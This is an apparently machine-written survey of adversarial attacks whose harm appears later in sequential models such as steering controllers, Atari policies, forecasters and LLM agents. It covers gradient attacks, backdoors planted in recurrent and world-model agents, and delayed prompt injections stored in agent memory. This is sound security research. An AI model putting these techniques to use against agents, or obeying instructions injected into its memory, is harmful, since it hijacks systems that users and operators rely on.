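# Adversarial attacks with delayed effects on sequential decision models

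## Sequential models and adversarial perturbations

A sequential decision model is a machine-learning system that receives an input and produces an output, such as an action or a forecast, at each time step. An adversarial attack on such a model changes its inputs to make the output wrong. The model carries information forward from earlier inputs, and its actions may change the situations it encounters later, so an attack with delayed effects can change an input at one step to cause damage at a later one.

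Suppose a steering controller reads a camera image twenty times a second, and an attacker alters one image by an amount too small for a person to notice. For the next three seconds, the controller receives unaltered images and keeps the car in its lane. Then it steers too wide at a bend it would normally take without trouble. Inspecting the image from the bend would reveal nothing wrong, because the attacker altered only the earlier image.

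That case is invented, but researchers have measured something close to it. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed an adversarial patch in the camera views of a simulated robot arm, then removed it and let the arm's control model continue with clean images. On a set of long manipulation tasks, the model completed only 36.2% of episodes after the patch had affected the arm for two seconds. As a control, the researchers gave the arm action errors of the same size in random directions, and the model completed 89.9%, so the size of the errors alone does not explain the damage. Unlike in the steering example, the patch disturbed the arm's movements immediately. The lasting harm came from the arm and the objects being in the wrong places when the clean images returned.

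### Decision processes and policies

The Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of acting over time. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's state at each time step is its battery charge, which is either high or low. Its possible actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the charge is low, return to base to recharge. Transition probabilities determine how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. For example, a search begun on a high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and low otherwise. Each action also brings a numerical reward, such as one point per can, or −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

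The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 4 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy for the can robot is to search whenever the charge is high and recharge whenever it is low. The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, and the action-value function q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Suppose that a search brings in two cans on average unless the battery dies, that the two outcomes of each search are equally likely, and that γ = 0.5. Then v(high) =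 3.2 and v(low) = 1.6. On a low charge, q is 1.6 for recharging and 0.7 for searching.

Those last two figures show how much a simple attack can reduce the return. If someone makes the battery gauge read "high" for one step while the charge is low, the policy searches when it should recharge, and the expected return drops by 0.9. The robot loses 0.5 of this in the same step and the other 0.4 afterwards, when the gauge is correct again, because a robot that has just searched is more likely to be short of charge than one that has just recharged.

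The gauge also shows why the state must be distinguished from the model's input. In a partially observable process, the policy receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of the video game Pong, where a single screen shows the ball's position but not its direction or speed. An attack on observations changes only what the policy receives, not the environment. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes such attacks from attacks on the dynamics, which alter how the environment responds. It also notes that perturbations compound along a trajectory in reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary supervised learning.

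### How a model holds the past

A Pong player needs earlier screens to work out the ball's velocity. The simplest way to provide them is a frame stack, which combines the most recent screens into one input. The deep Q-network, a game-playing model that estimates q with a neural network, stacks the last four screens. Hausknecht and Stone point out that it therefore cannot master a game that depends on anything older. The same limit applies to an attacker, because a screen altered before it enters the stack stays in the input for only four decisions.

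Many forecasting models work in the same way, but the term for them is "input window". A model that predicts electricity demand every hour from the previous 168 hourly readings has an input window of one week. A falsified reading enters at the newest position, moves back one place each hour, and leaves after a week.

A recurrent network has no such cut-off. It keeps a hidden state, an internal vector that it updates at every step. Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, write it as a pair of functions:

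y(t) = f(x(t), h(t))

h(t+1) = g(x(t), h(t))

Here x(t) is the input, h(t) the hidden state and y(t) the output. The first input affects h(2), which affects h(3), and so on, so changing it can in principle alter every later output. The size of the effect depends on g and, in the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, on learned gates that keep or discard information. The equations also cover the other two arrangements if h(t) is the stored frames or readings and g drops the oldest and adds the newest.

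Hausknecht and Stone tested whether a hidden state can carry information from one step to later ones. They replaced one layer of the deep Q-network with an LSTM layer of the same size and fed the network a single screen per step. Over nine Atari games, this network did roughly as well on average as the version with four screens. It also played well in a variant of Pong that blanks each screen with probability one half. Individual units in the LSTM layer responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle, which can't be detected from a single screen. An attacker who wants an early change to affect later decisions would also have to rely on the hidden state to carry its effect forward.

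### Perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a vector η that the attacker adds to the input, so that the model receives x + η in place of x. A perturbation budget limits the attack, because anyone could break a controller by changing its input without limit. The budget is usually a bound ε on a norm, a measure of the size of η. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one number in the input. The l2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For η = (0.03, −0.04), the l-infinity norm is 0.04 and the l2 norm is 0.05. An l-infinity budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel or reading by up to ε. Under an l2 budget, the attacker can change a few of them more by leaving others unchanged.

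Joe and colleagues apply the limit ε separately at each step, which still allows an attacker to alter every step in the sequence. A budget can also cap how many steps the attacker may alter, or for how long. For delayed effects, that cap matters at least as much as ε.

Small perturbations can have large effects because inputs have many components. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn. Four Pong screens of 84 by 84 pixels make 28,224 inputs. With ε = 0.001 and m = 0.1, the score moves by about 2.8, although no pixel changes by more than a thousandth of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In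 *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm to a trained Pong policy, while perturbations computed from the model's gradient succeeded at far lower levels.

### Two gradient methods

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, carries this idea over to neural networks. The attacker takes a loss J that measures how wrong the output is, computes its gradient with respect to the input, and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

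η = ε · sign(∇J)

Suppose a controller reads x = (0.5, 0.4), computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂, and steers left if the score is negative and right if it is positive. The score is −0.2, so the controller correctly steers left. The loss rises with the score, so the signs of its gradient are (+, −). Adding ε = 0.05 times these signs changes the input to (0.55, 0.35) and the score to 1.10 − 1.05 = 0.05, so the controller steers right.

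Projected gradient descent takes repeated, smaller steps. After each step it projects the result back into the permitted region, which for an l-infinity budget means clipping any number that has changed by more than the budget. With a step of 0.03, the first move gives (0.53, 0.37) and a score of −0.05, which still means left. The second would give (0.56, 0.34), which exceeds the budget, so the projection returns it to (0.55, 0.35). Here the two methods agree because the score is linear. In a neural network the gradient changes from place to place, and taking several steps lets the method follow changes that a single long step would miss.

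In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested the reliability of the repeated method by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. Their models classified still images, where the loss comes directly from the altered input, so the result may not carry over to a loss many steps downstream.

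A policy poses a further difficulty because nobody has labelled each screen with the correct action. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assumed that the trained policy plays well and used its top-ranked action as the label. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, describes the same substitution. The deep Q-network needed another adjustment because it always takes the action with the highest value, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves the action unchanged and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues converted the action values into probabilities, but only to compute the attack.

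### Access, aim and point of entry

Both methods need the model's gradient, so it matters what the attacker knows about the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none beyond perhaps the ability to send queries and read the answers, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. An attacker with white-box access to a recurrent model who has seen all the inputs so far can also compute the current hidden state.

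An attacker can often disrupt a policy without having access to it. Huang and colleagues trained their own policy on the same game, computed perturbations against it, and applied them to the target policy. The perturbations were less effective when the attacker knew less, but in most games they still did significant damage, even when the target policy had been trained with a different learning algorithm.

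Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular output the attacker has chosen. Joe and colleagues let the attacker set a target for every time step, and the targets can differ between steps. For the steering controller, the attacker could choose normal steering on the straight and a hard left at the bend.

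The attacks discussed so far are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model but not the model itself. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in the model during training or distribution and later activates with a particular input pattern, called the trigger. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM agent to walk to its user's chosen destination on a grid unless a coloured patch appeared. In their demonstration, the patch was visible only at the twelfth time step, and the agent went to the attacker's destination instead. From outside, this can look just like a delayed evasion attack, with one odd input early on and bad behaviour on clean inputs later. But Yang and colleagues could train the agent to remember the patch, whereas an evasion attacker has to find an input that a normally trained model happens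 to retain in a harmful way. Controlling who trains and supplies a model can keep out backdoors but does nothing against evasion.

### The first attacks on policies

Attacks on observations have become one of the most extensively studied threats to deep reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The early experiments were not designed to detect delayed effects. Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame seen by policies trained with three learning algorithms on four Atari games, and measured the lost reward, averaged over ten plays. In many cases, an l-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more, and at that size the altered images were identical to the originals once stored in the usual 8-bit format. Other attacks from the same year as Huang's perturbed only selected frames and left most unchanged.

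A drop in score shows that a policy is fragile, but not how long after a perturbation the harm occurs. If the attacker alters every frame, the policy never acts on a clean one, and a point lost because of the current frame lowers the score just as much as a point lost because of a frame from ten seconds earlier.

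## What makes an effect delayed

To distinguish delayed harm from immediate harm, an experimenter has to stop altering the inputs and watch what the model does next. This divides an episode into three periods.

### The timeline

The attack window is the set of steps at which the attacker alters what the model receives. The effect window is the set of steps at which the attacker wants the model's output, or the outcome, to be wrong. Between them lies the dormancy period, in which the inputs are clean and the model's behaviour should look normal. For the invented steering controller, which reads twenty images a second, the timeline might be:

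| Steps | Stretch | Images | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attack window | Altered | Normal |
| 1–60 | Dormancy period | Clean | Normal |
| 61–70 | Effect window | Clean | Too wide |

A delayed effect is harm in the effect window that the perturbation in the attack window caused.

"Clean" means only that the attacker does not alter the input. Steering works in a closed loop, where the model's outputs change its later inputs. If the altered image moves the car two centimetres to the left, every later image will differ slightly from the one the camera would otherwise have taken. Those images are still clean, because they accurately show where the car is.

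The attack window can outlast the attacker's activity. A screen altered once stays in a four-screen frame stack for four decisions, so all four belong to the attack window. Similarly, an instruction injected into a language model's conversation stays in its input for as long as it remains in the conversation history. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests attacks that plant an instruction in an agent's stored memory, and its experiments wipe the conversation between sessions. Otherwise the agent could read the instruction in its conversation history, and the attack would be an ordinary prompt injection (an instruction smuggled into the model's input) with a long context. If the agent saves the instruction as a note and reads it weeks later, the note is a consequence of the original attack, not a new alteration.

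*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) defines a delayed attack on a language-model agent as one in which untrusted content enters at time T₀ and causes a consequential action at a later time T₁, with no contact between the attacker and the agent in the interval. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses a coarser scale, which separates attacks that take effect within one call to the model from those that take effect within a session or across sessions. This scale is useful for sorting attacks, but it does not show how long an attack stays dormant within a session, which can be as long as sixty steps.

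### Running the episode twice

Harm that follows a perturbation may have another cause. The natural test is to run the episode twice, with the same starting point and random draws, and add the perturbation in only one run. Comparing the outputs step by step then shows whether they differ in the dormancy period, the effect window, or both.

Matching the randomness means matching every source of it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses separate noise terms for the next state, the observation, the agent's memory and the action. An experimenter who fixes the policy's random seed but lets the simulated traffic vary has matched only one of these.

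It is also unclear what "the same draw" means once the perturbation has changed the probabilities. Suppose a controller goes left, straight or right with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A program can lay these out in order along a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. The point 0.55 falls between 0.3 and 0.6, so the controller goes straight. If the perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the same point falls between 0.5 and 1, so the controller goes right. Yet the probability of going straight rose by a third and that of going right by only a quarter, so it seems odd to say that the perturbation turned "straight" into "right".

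Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a different method. It draws a separate number g for each option from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the option with the largest value of

log p + g

This gives every option its correct probability. When the experimenter holds the g values fixed, another option can replace the original choice only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. In the example, the controller still goes straight.

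Observed data cannot show which method is right, because both produce the same probabilities. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) warns that such counterfactuals are not unique, and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on their probabilities across a set of possible processes. An experimenter can choose one method and keep to it in a simulator, but not with a recording of a real drive.

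Comparing rates of harm avoids most of this problem. Let H(η) be the probability of harm in the effect window when the attacker adds the perturbation η, and H(0) the probability without it. The difference H(η) − H(0) is the same however the experimenter matches the random draws, because each term depends only on attacked runs or only on unattacked runs. Matching makes the estimate less noisy and lets the experimenter see when the two runs diverge.

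### Persistence, dormancy and control of timing

People who describe an attack as delayed may mean that its influence continues after the altered input is gone (persistence), that the model behaves normally until the harm occurs (dormancy), or that the harm occurs at a time the attacker chose (control of timing). Each can occur without the other two.

Wu and colleagues' attack on a robot arm shows only persistence. The arm kept failing after the patch was gone, but there was no quiet period, and the failure was not timed for a later moment.

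Behaviour often looks normal after a change to the input or state because the change has no lasting effect, and these cases are harmless. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made tiny changes to the state of simulated bodies controlled by trained policies. In simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, policies from two of the three training algorithms brought the changed run back towards the unchanged one. The behaviour looked normal after the change and would have continued to, because the influence died out. Normal behaviour after a suspicious input is therefore not evidence that harm will follow.

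The strategically timed attack gives the attacker control only over timing. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) observed that a wrong move in Pong hardly matters while the ball is far from the paddle. Their attacker computes the gap between the probabilities the policy assigns to its most and least preferred actions, and perturbs the screen only if the gap exceeds a threshold. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the gap is 0.86 and the attacker perturbs the screen, whereas with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the gap is 0.01 and the attacker waits. The perturbation pushes the policy towards its least preferred action. Over five Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking all of them. But each perturbation targets the action at the same step, so its effect is immediate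 even though the attacker waits to apply it.

Some attacks have only two of the three properties. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) perturbed a single frame to change a chosen later action. This attack had persistence and was meant to control timing, but the paper reports that the agent left its usual path at the next step. A fully delayed attack has all three properties, as does a backdoor whose trigger appears some time before the misbehaviour.

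### Attacks that resemble delayed ones

Lin and colleagues also describe an enchanting attack, which is not delayed, although it aims at a future state. The attacker picks a state for the agent to reach H steps later and uses a video-prediction model to forecast where a sequence of actions would lead. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end nearest the target, samples again from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats this for five rounds. The attacker then perturbs the current screen so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and repeats the whole procedure when the next screen arrives.

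To avoid choosing convenient targets, the researchers saved the game, took random actions for H steps, and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the game and attacked. For H below 40, the agent ended close enough to the target more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The attack did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where several randomly moving enemies made the predictions less accurate.

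This attacker plans dozens of steps ahead, but the attack has no dormancy period because the perturbations continue until the model reaches the target. The lookahead, which is the number of future steps the attacker simulates, is therefore different from the delay. The attack also does not need to persist in the model's memory, since a new perturbation steers every action.

In reward-delay attacks, the delay applies to the learner's rewards rather than to the attack's effect. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who controls the scheduling software of a system that is still learning. The attacker can't change any reward but can hold it back for up to eight steps, so that the learner credits it to the wrong action. The trained agents scored close to −21 in Pong, the lowest possible, and close to zero in Breakout. Releasing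 the held rewards at random worked about as well as the optimised attack, and doubling the maximum delay to sixteen steps made little difference. Even when the attacker had to keep the rewards in order, Pong scores stayed near −20.

Here the learning signal arrives late, but the resulting policy plays badly from its first move, so the failure is not delayed. The attack also changes the policy itself, so it is not an evasion attack.

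### Hard cases

Suppose a maze has a single reward of 1 at the exit, which the agent normally reaches at step 20. At step 3 an altered image makes the agent turn into a one-way passage to a dead end. The rewards in the attacked and unattacked runs are identical until step 20, so the delay measured by rewards is 17 steps. There is no delay if it is measured by actions, which differ at step 3, or by the value function, since the expected return without discounting falls from 1 to 0 at the turn.

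This counts as a delayed effect on the outcome, but the agent's decision was wrong immediately. Someone watching the agent could have noticed the error at step 3, but could not have noticed one in the steering controller before the bend, where it makes its only bad decision. Total reward alone does not distinguish the two cases. The can-collecting robot is an intermediate case, because the false battery reading reduces its reward both immediately and later.

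Delayed harm can also come from an opponent that never tampers with anything. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a very strong Go program. In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. It could still have saved a large, threatened group of stones until move 189, but it failed to and lost the group. The game resembles a delayed attack because all seems well for a long time before a sudden collapse.

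The attack on KataGo still falls outside the definition. KataGo saw the true board throughout, and the opponent moved every other turn, so the attacker never stopped acting. The matched comparison also fails, because Go cannot be played without an opponent's moves. One could substitute a different opponent, but the result would depend on which one. A perturbation budget has no obvious meaning either, since only the rules of the game limit the opponent.

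The hardest case is a run that would have gone wrong after almost any disturbance. Young and Pugeault changed the torso angle of a simulated walker by 0.0005 degrees in either direction, using a deterministic simulator and policy. The runs looked alike for about 50 steps and then diverged, with large differences in total reward. This example passes the matched comparison, since only the change in angle can explain the difference, and it has a quiet period. But nobody chose that change to do harm at step 50, and another change of similar size might have had the same effect or improved the result. If an attacker had computed a perturbation for this walker and the walker had fallen at step 70, the fall would be very weak evidence of the attacker's skill.

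### Base rates

The remedy is to measure the base rate at which the later output would differ anyway, both with no attack and with random noise of the same size as the perturbation. The walker requires both measurements because, without randomness, its unattacked runs never differ. Its rate with no attack is therefore zero, and only the rate with random noise shows how unstable it is.

For a policy that picks its actions at random, the first part can be very large. Let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities of the actions at some step. Two independent draws both give action i with probability pᵢ², so they differ with probability

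1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If a policy chooses among six equally likely actions, two independent draws differ with probability 1 − 6/36, or 83%. An experimenter who reruns an episode with fresh random draws and finds a different action 85% of the time has therefore found almost no effect beyond chance. If the policy takes one action with probability 0.9 and each of the other five with probability 0.02, two draws differ 19% of the time.

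The base rate also depends on what counts as success. If the attacker must produce one particular action out of six equally likely ones, that action will occur by chance 17% of the time, so a targeted attack with a 60% success rate is far more impressive than an untargeted one with 85%. A longer effect window raises the base rate. If any changed action within ten steps counts as a success, and the policy has the 0.9 and 0.02 probabilities at each step with independent draws, two unattacked runs will differ somewhere in the window about 88% of the time.

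Matching the random draws reduces the unattacked rate to zero, but only for runs without a perturbation. Once a perturbation has moved the car or the walker, the same random numbers apply to different situations, and the two runs can diverge for reasons unrelated to the attacker's aim, so the comparison with random noise is still necessary.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) shows how much the correction can matter. Kaplanski had a small OpenAI model continue a text for 30 steps, adding each output to the end of the text. The model saw only the last 12,000 characters. Each starting text had two control runs and one run in which Kaplanski inserted a passage partway through. The passage came from late in a different run, so it resembled the model's own writing. An automatic procedure sorted the text at the end of each run into one of twelve clusters by similarity.

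Raw switching is the share of treated runs that ended in a different cluster from their control. The stochastic floor is the share of control pairs that ended in different clusters, which was 34.7% over 600 pairs. Net switching is raw switching minus the floor. A stricter measure, persistent escape, counts only runs that changed cluster right after the insertion and were in that new cluster at the end.

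| Inserted tokens | Raw switching | Net switching | Persistent escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Most of the apparent effect at 20 tokens is therefore due to chance. The longer passages had a real effect, due to their content as well as their length. In a smaller pilot, off-topic passages left raw switching at only 22% to 26%.

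The 12,000-character limit also matters, because it usually removed the inserted passage from the model's input before the run ended. When Kaplanski gave the model the whole text, 75% to 80% of runs with 1,500-token passages left their original cluster at the insertion and ended outside it. The passage stayed in the input until the end of these runs, so the attack window never closed and the result is not a delayed effect.

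Persistent escape measures lasting influence well but dormancy poorly, because it requires an immediate change. Of the 200 runs with 400 inserted tokens, 69 changed cluster at the insertion. Of these, 32 stayed in the new cluster, 13 returned to the old one and 24 ended elsewhere. Raw switching was 67%, so 134 runs ended in a different cluster from their control, and at least 65 of them had not changed at the insertion. An effect with a quiet period would be among those 65 runs, but chance could also account for all of them, since the floor alone predicts about 69 switches in 200 runs. To separate the two, an experimenter would need to compare the treated runs that did not change at the insertion with control runs that also stayed in their cluster at that step.

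## How an early perturbation survives until later

Once the inputs are clean again, an attack can have a delayed effect only if the model's memory still holds a trace of the altered input, the environment is in a different state because the model acted on that input, or both.

### Memory and environment as carriers

A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. If that observation is clean, the policy acts as it would in any other run that had reached the same situation. An attacker can therefore cause delayed harm only through the environment, by provoking an action that leads the agent into a situation it would not otherwise be in. In an open loop, a model's outputs do not affect its later inputs, so an attack on a memoryless model cannot have a delayed effect. Forecasters mostly work in an open loop, and an early change can reach their later outputs only through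 the hidden state or the input window, where its position matters.

If a policy uses a frame stack of length n, its input no longer includes an altered screen after n decisions. The alteration affects later decisions only if it changed the agent's actions while it was in the stack. Later screens then differ from what they would have been, and that difference can last indefinitely.

Dormancy further limits what can carry the perturbation forward. If the random draws match and the model takes the same actions as in the unattacked run until the dormancy period ends, the environment passes through the same states, so any later difference must come from the model's memory. An attack that works through the environment has to change at least one action early on, and the model's behaviour looks normal only if that change is very small or seems like a reasonable choice. For example, a steering controller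 with no memory would have to drift a few centimetres on the straight, and the drift would have to grow into a wide turn at the bend.

### A memory with one number

The simplest recurrent memory is a single number, updated at every step:

h(t+1) = a·h(t) + x(t)

Suppose an attacker adds 0.1 to the input x at one step. The states of the attacked and unattacked runs differ by 0.1 when the change first enters the state, and by 0.1·aᵏ after k further steps, because all other inputs are the same in both runs and cancel out.

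| a | On entry | 5 steps later | 20 steps later | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.05 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 1.15 |

With a = 0.9, the difference halves about every 6.6 steps. The attacker would have to add 0.82 at the start to have 0.1 left after 20 steps, and 19 to have the same amount left after 50. A fixed perturbation budget therefore limits the delay.

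With a = 1.05, the difference doubles about every 14 steps, and this growth can produce a dormancy period by itself. If the difference starts at 0.1 and the output goes wrong only when the difference exceeds 0.2, the model behaves normally for 14 steps and fails at the fifteenth. If the difference starts at 0.05, the model fails at the twenty-ninth step, so the smaller perturbation has the longer delay.

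An attacker who alters several inputs in a row can build up a larger difference in the state. With a = 0.9, adding 0.1 at every step makes the difference grow towards 1.0. Alternating between +0.1 and −0.1 leaves a difference of only about 0.05, because each change mostly cancels the one before.

### Jacobians and forget gates

A real hidden state has many components that influence one another, so a matrix takes the place of a. The Jacobian J(t) contains the derivatives of h(t+1) with respect to h(t), and G(t) contains the derivatives of h(t+1) with respect to the input x(t). A small input change η at step t leads to the following difference k steps after it enters the state:

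δh(t+1+k) ≈ J(t+k) ⋯ J(t+2) J(t+1) G(t) η

If every Jacobian shrinks every difference by at least some fixed proportion, the dynamics are contracting and the perturbation's influence decays geometrically. If the product of the Jacobians stretches some direction, a change in that direction grows. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures the long-run average logarithmic growth per step. In the one-number example it is ln a, which is −0.105 for a = 0.9 and 0.049 for a = 1.05.

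An attacker who knows the Jacobians can perturb the state in a direction that decays slowly. Suppose each step multiplies one component of the state by 0.5 and another by 0.99. Twenty steps after both are changed by 0.1, almost none of the change remains in the first component, while 0.08 remains in the second. Random noise spreads over all the components, so little of it goes into the ones that decay slowly. This is one reason a computed perturbation can last longer than noise of the same size.

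Even a difference that must eventually vanish can grow first. Take a state with two components, u and v:

u(t+1) = 0.9u(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = 0.9v(t)

If the attacker raises v by 0.1, the change in u is 0 at that moment and 0.1 one step later. It peaks at 0.39 after nine or ten steps and falls to 0.03 after fifty. An output that depends only on u would be almost normal at first, clearly wrong around the tenth step and normal again later. A stable memory can therefore delay an effect, but not indefinitely.

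In an LSTM, the forget gate plays the part of a. The network keeps a cell state c and updates it by

c(t+1) = f(t)·c(t) + i(t)·z(t)

where z is new content, i controls how much of it enters, and the forget gate f, a number between 0 and 1 for each component, controls how much of the old content stays. Twenty steps with f = 0.99 keep 82% of a change, while a single step with f = 0.01 removes nearly all of it. The network computes f afresh from each input, so a clean input during the dormancy period can erase what the attacker put in, and an attacker planning a long delay has to predict those inputs. Since f never exceeds 1, a change can grow only by a less direct route, in which the cell state alters the network's output and that output alters the next gates.

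### When the states must separate

Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a condition under which a perturbation that drives the hidden states apart must exist. They treat the network as a system in continuous time and follow the difference e between the perturbed and unperturbed hidden states:

de/dt = A·e + B·δ

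Here δ is the input perturbation, B describes how strongly it acts on the state, and A describes how the existing difference feeds back on itself. Their condition uses the matrix measure, defined as

μ(M) = lim (‖I + θM‖ − 1)/θ as θ → 0 from above

Unlike a norm, μ can be negative. In one dimension μ(−A) is −A, so the condition μ(−A) < 0 means that A is positive and any difference grows. With more components, it means that differences in every direction grow. If the condition holds at all times, for any original input there is a perturbation that makes the states separate steadily. They continue to separate after the attacker sets δ to zero, which is why the condition matters for delayed effects.

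The condition is very hard to meet. In a simple network, h(t+1) = tanh(Uh(t) + Wx(t) + b), each unit's weight on itself must exceed cosh²(z) plus the sum of the absolute weights from all other units, where z is the total input to the unit. For a single unit with a self-weight of 2 and no outside input, z = 2h, so the inequality holds only while h is between about −0.44 and 0.44. Closer to −1 or 1, the unit saturates and differences shrink.

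Deka and colleagues state the inequality for every h between −1 and 1, but no weights can satisfy it over that whole range, because for some h in it z is at least as large as the self-weight u, and cosh²(u) is greater than u for every u. The condition can still hold in part of the range, so for this kind of network it guarantees growth only until the units saturate.

The same analysis gives an upper bound on the separation. The size of the state Jacobian enters the bound exponentially and the size of the input Jacobian only linearly, so the recurrent weights matter more than the input weights for how far an early change can spread. The paper's experiments perturb the whole sequence, so they do not test whether the effect of an attack survives after the attack ends. In one experiment, the accuracy of a network that read handwritten digits row by row fell from 96% to about 30% when each pixel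 could change by up to 0.1.

### What trained memories retain

Trained recurrent policies seem to shrink perturbations more often than they amplify them. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes policies whose hidden states settle into a repeating cycle during a task. When the researchers pushed the hidden state once in a random direction and changed nothing else, it returned to the same cycle across many environments and training seeds. However, they compared the paths in a low-dimensional projection, and a random push is a poor test of what a deliberately chosen one could do, so they may have missed directions in which a perturbation fades slowly.

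A perturbation can also last a long time in a stable network. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports Lyapunov exponents that peak at around −0.004 for a maze-running agent with a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM. If this is a rate per step, 92% of a small difference remains after 20 steps and half remains after about 173. For a controller that makes twenty decisions a second, 173 steps take almost nine seconds.

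Isolated changes were less effective against DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model (a network that predicts how the environment will respond to its actions) and carries a recurrent hidden state. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *CIVA* that this state smooths out brief, high-frequency perturbations, an effect they call "recurrent dilution". On a simulated walker, a method that computed a separate perturbation for each frame reduced the reward by 1.84%. Repeating one fixed pattern on every frame reduced it by 23.25%, and their own attack, which varies slowly within 32 chosen directions, reduced it by 26.07%. These results agree with the one-number example, in which constant pushes accumulate and alternating ones cancel. But the methods also have different objectives, and all of them kept perturbing the images, so the figures do not show how long the effect of a single change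 lasts.

A backdoor experiment allows a closer comparison of two kinds of memory. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained world models to steer an agent towards one fixed action whenever a magenta sphere appeared. They then removed the sphere and measured how far the agent's actions were from the fixed action, with 0 meaning an exact match.

| Agent | Memory | Sphere visible | After removal | After removal, no backdoor |
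|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | Recurrent state | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| TD-MPC2 | Short run of recent observations | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The results for both agents are averages over the same two control tasks. R2-Dreamer, the recurrent agent, kept taking the attacker's action, while TD-MPC2 returned to normal. The agents have different memories, but the attacks also differed, because the researchers trained the effect to outlast the sphere by eight steps in R2-Dreamer and by only two in TD-MPC2.

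That part of the training matters a great deal. When Huang, Liang and colleagues left it out for DreamerV3 on one task, the distance after removal rose from 0.008 to 0.80, compared with 0.93 for an agent without a backdoor. The recurrent state was able to retain the influence, but retained little of it without that training.

### Instability in the closed loop

The same mathematics applies to the environment if the state includes the positions and velocities of physical objects. A walker or car has contracting dynamics if it corrects small errors. If the errors grow instead, an early disturbance still affects later states.

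The policy helps determine whether an early perturbation grows. Young and Pugeault found that their simulated bodies had a largest Lyapunov exponent of zero when the controller took no action. Trained policies made it positive in all the walker and cheetah tasks, and DreamerV3 made it slightly positive even when balancing a pole on a cart. In *Humanoid Walk*, a more complex simulated task, *GIFT* (2026) describes a state change of 0.0001 that grew into a very different movement under a policy trained only for reward. After additional training for stability, the policy kept the disturbed movements close together in the same body and environment.

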